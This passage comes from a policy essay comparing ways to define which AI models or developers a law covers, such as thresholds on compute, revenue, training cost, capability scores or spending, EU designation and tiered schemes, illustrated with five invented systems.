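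A developer can also avoid some rules by splitting a system. Suppose B's developer replaced it with one model that scores 80 in coding, 10 in biology and 85 in cyber, and another that scores 75 in biology and 10 in the other two. Neither would meet the "all" rule or the average rule, but a customer with both could do everything B could. The "any" rule would still cover the first model because of its coding and cyber scores.

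Legislators can combine "any" and "all" to get whatever consistent result they want for a given list of systems. For example, to cover every system except E, a rule could apply to systems that score at least as high as C on all three abilities, or at least as high as D on all three. Choosing the thresholds is the hard part, because future systems may have unexpected scores.

Adding compute to the rule can bring reversals back, because compute is not an ability. A rule that requires both an average of 60 and more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP covers A and C but not B, even though B beats C on every ability. A rule that requires either 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or a score of 80 on any ability covers A, B, C and D, with no reversal. But this rule would omit a new system that was trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and scored 75, 60 and 70, even though that system would also beat C on every ability.

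### Adding revenue or cost

California's SB 53 is mostly an "all" rule, because most of its requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers that exceed only the compute threshold must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its languages and intended uses. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

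The legislature added the revenue condition to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. Revenue shows roughly whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, even if it had trained the world's most capable model. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay exempt for months after passing $500 million.

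A model can also be risky without meeting the compute condition. Singer and Phillips-Robins give the example of DeepSeek's latest models in late 2025, which were below the threshold. US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain that legislators added the cost condition because computing gets cheaper, so a threshold based only on compute would eventually cover far more than frontier models.

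In effect, the cost condition raises the compute threshold as prices fall. At $2 per chip-hour, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs about $112 million, so the two conditions nearly coincide. If the price halved, $100 million would buy about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the bill would cover only models above that. The higher threshold would protect small developers, but better training methods are a reason to lower it.

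*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* argues that either cost or compute alone should be enough to trigger a law, because developers can trade one for the other. Generating training data by machine takes a lot of computing but little money, while paying people to write it costs a lot but takes little computing. Suppose a developer plans to use 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and spend $110 million. If it paid people to write some of its data instead, its compute might fall to 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and its costs rise to $130 million. It would then escape a rule that applied only when both thresholds were crossed, but not a rule that applied when either was.

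Separate triggers also help when one figure is missing. If a developer buys data from another company's model, it may not know how much computing was involved, but it knows what it paid. Cost figures can still mislead. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model, but that figure excluded the cost of training R1, whose answers V3 learned from.

### A line plus official judgement

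The EU adds official discretion to its presumption about models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent. For this decision, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act tells the Commission to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or related figures such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
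- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
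- the number of registered end-users.

Only the criterion on business users includes a number, and none of the criteria has a weight. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. The Commission could therefore give great weight to a single ability, which a fixed average would not allow.

Providers can also rebut the presumption, but only "exceptionally", according to the text of Article 52 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria for rebuttal as qualitative and discretionary.

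For the five invented systems, the presumption would cover A, B and C. If C's provider showed that C was well behind the most advanced models, and the Commission designated D for its ability in biology, the final list would be A, B and D, the same as under the "any" rule. But the procedure doesn't guarantee a consistent list. If B's provider hired better lawyers and won an exemption while C's provider never applied for one, the EU's rules would cover C but not B.

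The Commission might have difficulty designating D. Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models, so a system that only designed proteins would probably fall outside it. If D did count as general-purpose, the Commission would still have to argue that excellence in biology made its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

The criteria on users concern a different kind of risk. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out that a widely used model can do harm without being especially capable. For example, a chatbot with a slight political bias could shift public opinion if millions of people used it. They consider such harms less severe than the worst a highly capable model might cause, but think they are almost certainly happening already.

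They also note that these harms need different methods of detection and prevention. A rule that covers models for either high capability or high reach therefore groups together models that pose different problems. Duties written for highly capable models, such as protecting the model from theft, may do little about the harms that come from wide reach.

### The highest tier and the weighted score

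Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a version of the "any" rule with more than two outcomes. They sort systems into three tiers, which determine who may use them. Anyone could use a system in the lowest tier, even anonymously, while only approved organisations could use one in the highest. Four axes each indicate a tier, and the system goes into the highest of them:

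- Capability includes compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities.
- Autonomy runs from 0, for systems that only answer prompts, to 4, for those that can acquire resources or change how they are deployed.
- Domain consequence is higher for uses such as biological design or running power grids.
- Usage and safety covers the system's declared purpose and the evidence that it is safe.

Under this scheme, D would need special treatment because of its field, whatever its coding score. A large training run can put a system into a higher tier, but a small one does not guarantee a low tier. A developer also cannot get a lower tier by calling a powerful system educational. Toh and Jain want an independent body to assign the tiers, because assignments by developers would lack outside verification and legislators would be slow.

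The disadvantage is that one high rating overrides all the others. A simple program with little general ability could be placed in the top tier because a company uses it in aviation. That tier may be right for aviation, but it would be excessive for the same program elsewhere.

In *Beyond Compute*, Watson proposes a weighted average of 13 dimensions, each scored on a scale such as 0 to 10. Autonomy and emergent capabilities (which include benchmark results) have the largest weights, at 11% each. Deceptiveness gets 8%, and training compute gets 7%.

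With so many dimensions, no single danger can raise the total much. A system with 10 for deceptiveness and 0 for everything else would score 0.8 out of 10. The score can also depend more on how developers build and share a system than on what it can do. Open-source release, distributed training and unusual hardware together carry 22% of the weight, twice as much as emergent capabilities.

The direction of each scale matters too. Watson gives a weight of 8% to value alignment, meaning how well a system's goals match human values. If a well-aligned system scored 10, making a system safer would push it towards the threshold, and the rule would no longer be a sensible measure of danger. A score of 10 would have to mean the worst alignment.

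### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should mainly classify companies, not models. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare this to banking, where products change constantly and the law regulates the institution. By contrast, the law approves drugs one at a time, and drugs don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

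Some of the risks they describe don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also own a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Together the two could be more dangerous than either alone, and a rule that tests them separately could miss this.

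Regulating companies also avoids the need to define a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, and a law based on models has to specify when the result counts as a new one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in its models.

A rule based on companies can look inconsistent when we compare their models. Suppose one company makes both A and E and spends $3 billion a year, while another makes C and spends $400 million. The rule covers the maker of E but not the maker of C, even though C dominates E. Defenders of the rule can reply that the large company's security and management matter because of A, and that the law need not impose duties specific to E.

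A company might try to escape the rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that small companies might one day build very dangerous systems. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer if such systems became widespread, though a separate rule could cover the companies if only a few made them. Their sample rule also counts only spending on general-purpose AI, so it would miss D's developer, however much it spent, if it made only specialised biology models.

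A law can mix the two approaches by using one large model to identify a company and then regulating the whole company. SB 53 does this for some duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of counting compute.

### Comparing systems with the best available

Instead of using a fixed line, a rule can also cover whichever systems are near the frontier at the time. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, industry and government mostly agree that laws should recognise the most advanced systems as a distinct category.

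Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI to include systems up to a year behind the best. They compare this with the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Under the Forum's definition, models can be compared on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities.

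Both definitions depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose only A, of the five systems, has been widely deployed for 12 months. B outperforms A on average but doesn't dominate it, because A is better at coding. D outperforms A only in biology. A regulator could therefore count B, D, both or neither as frontier models, depending on what "outperforms" means.

A relative rule doesn't need regular updates, but it makes planning harder, because a developer would have to predict its rivals' results to know whether the law would cover its next model. The rule may also cover B in 2026 but not a better system in 2029, because the frontier has moved. Exempting the better system makes sense if the danger has fallen, for instance because defenders have used newer systems to fix software vulnerabilities. It makes less sense for engineered viruses, which may be just as hard to stop as before.

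### A cheap test, then a thorough one

A regulator can reduce the cost of testing by first selecting models by training compute, then running the full set of safety tests only on those. If the full set cost $1 million per model, testing the 201 or more models that Epoch AI had counted above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would cost more than $200 million, while testing the 18 or so above 10<sup>25</sup> would cost about $18 million.

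The first stage can use other measures besides compute. Suppose a regulator fully tests any system that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or scored at least 80 on a short biology test. Systems A, B, C and D qualify. If the law then covers systems that score at least 70 in cyber or 80 in biology, it covers A, B and D but not C. Giving every system the short test adds some cost, but only four of the five need the full tests.

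Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for narrow systems. An audit could be required when a system crosses any one of several thresholds, one for general capability and others for specific risks. They also mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions, so that fewer harmless systems go through a full audit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger a law, developers have a reason not to look for them. A two-stage rule partly solves this problem, because a developer above the first threshold has to run the tests. It could still run them badly, for example by giving the model too little time on each task. Outside testers would help, if they had enough access to the model.

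### Weighing the options

Bommasani and colleagues object to thresholds based on a company's general size because these miss small but influential developers, such as DeepSeek, and include large companies that are only trying out AI. This objection applies to SB 53's revenue condition if the condition is meant to find dangerous developers, but less so if it is meant to spare small ones. It also applies less to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which uses spending on AI research, a measure specific to the industry.

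They don't rely on training compute alone, partly because models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of it. They also want legislators to be able to change a measure's value or replace the measure altogether.

| Rule | Can a developer know its status before training? | Main cost | Likely way to escape | Covers D? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Usually | Counting operations | More efficient methods, or computing that doesn't count | No |
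| Compute and revenue | Usually | Counting operations and checking accounts | Staying below either line | No |
| High score on any dangerous ability | No | A test for each ability | Failing tests on purpose | Yes |
| Weighted average | No | Tests, and disputes about weights | Lowering scores on harmless abilities | No |
| Spending on general-purpose AI | Usually | Checking accounts | Splitting the company | No |
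| Closeness to the best systems | No | Regular testing of many systems | Failing tests on purpose | Only if biology can qualify it |
| Compute, then tests | First stage only | Tests for a few systems | Staying below the first line | Only with an extra trigger |
| Official designation | No | Expert staff and legal disputes | Persuading officials | Possibly |

Giving officials discretion over a rule makes it quicker to adapt but harder to predict. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission can change the existing threshold and add new ones. SB 53 originally let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations. This gave developers more certainty, but correcting a bad threshold now takes a new law.

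In the most extreme case, officials decide at their own discretion and publish no threshold. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". Such a system could in principle stop any dangerous model, including one with narrow capabilities. But developers cannot plan for criteria they don't know, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

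### The case for a simple line

Defenders of a single compute threshold can admit that it misclassifies some models and still argue that the alternatives are worse. A more accurate rule usually needs test results, which arrive later and are easier to dispute. If the duties are light, such as publishing a safety framework, regulating a harmless model does little damage, and a slightly more accurate rule may not be worth years of argument about which tests to use and how to weight them.

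A simple threshold also makes mistakes easier to see. When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, it was clear that the threshold was missing some of the most capable systems. If officials had left out the same models after weighing seven criteria together, outsiders would have found it much harder to show that the decision was wrong.

Caputo (2025) adds that governments can track the resources that large training runs need, roughly predict what the resulting models will be able to do, and prepare in advance. But Caputo thinks this argument is weakening, because evidence is growing that developers can no longer rely on ever larger pre-training runs for progress.

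The case is also weaker when the law imposes heavier duties. If the government can block the release of any model that crosses the line, regulating a harmless model is expensive, and failing to regulate a dangerous one defeats the purpose of the law. Better tests are then worth using even if they cause more trouble.

Defenders of simple lines still need a way to handle narrow systems such as D. They could add a second simple line, as Executive Order 14110 did with its threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. If D had been trained that way, this line would cover it and leave out E, a weak general system, without requiring tests of either. A developer could try to avoid the line by adding ordinary text until biological sequences no longer made up most of the training data. Counting only the operations used to train on biological data would prevent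 this, but regulators would need to know what was in the training data.
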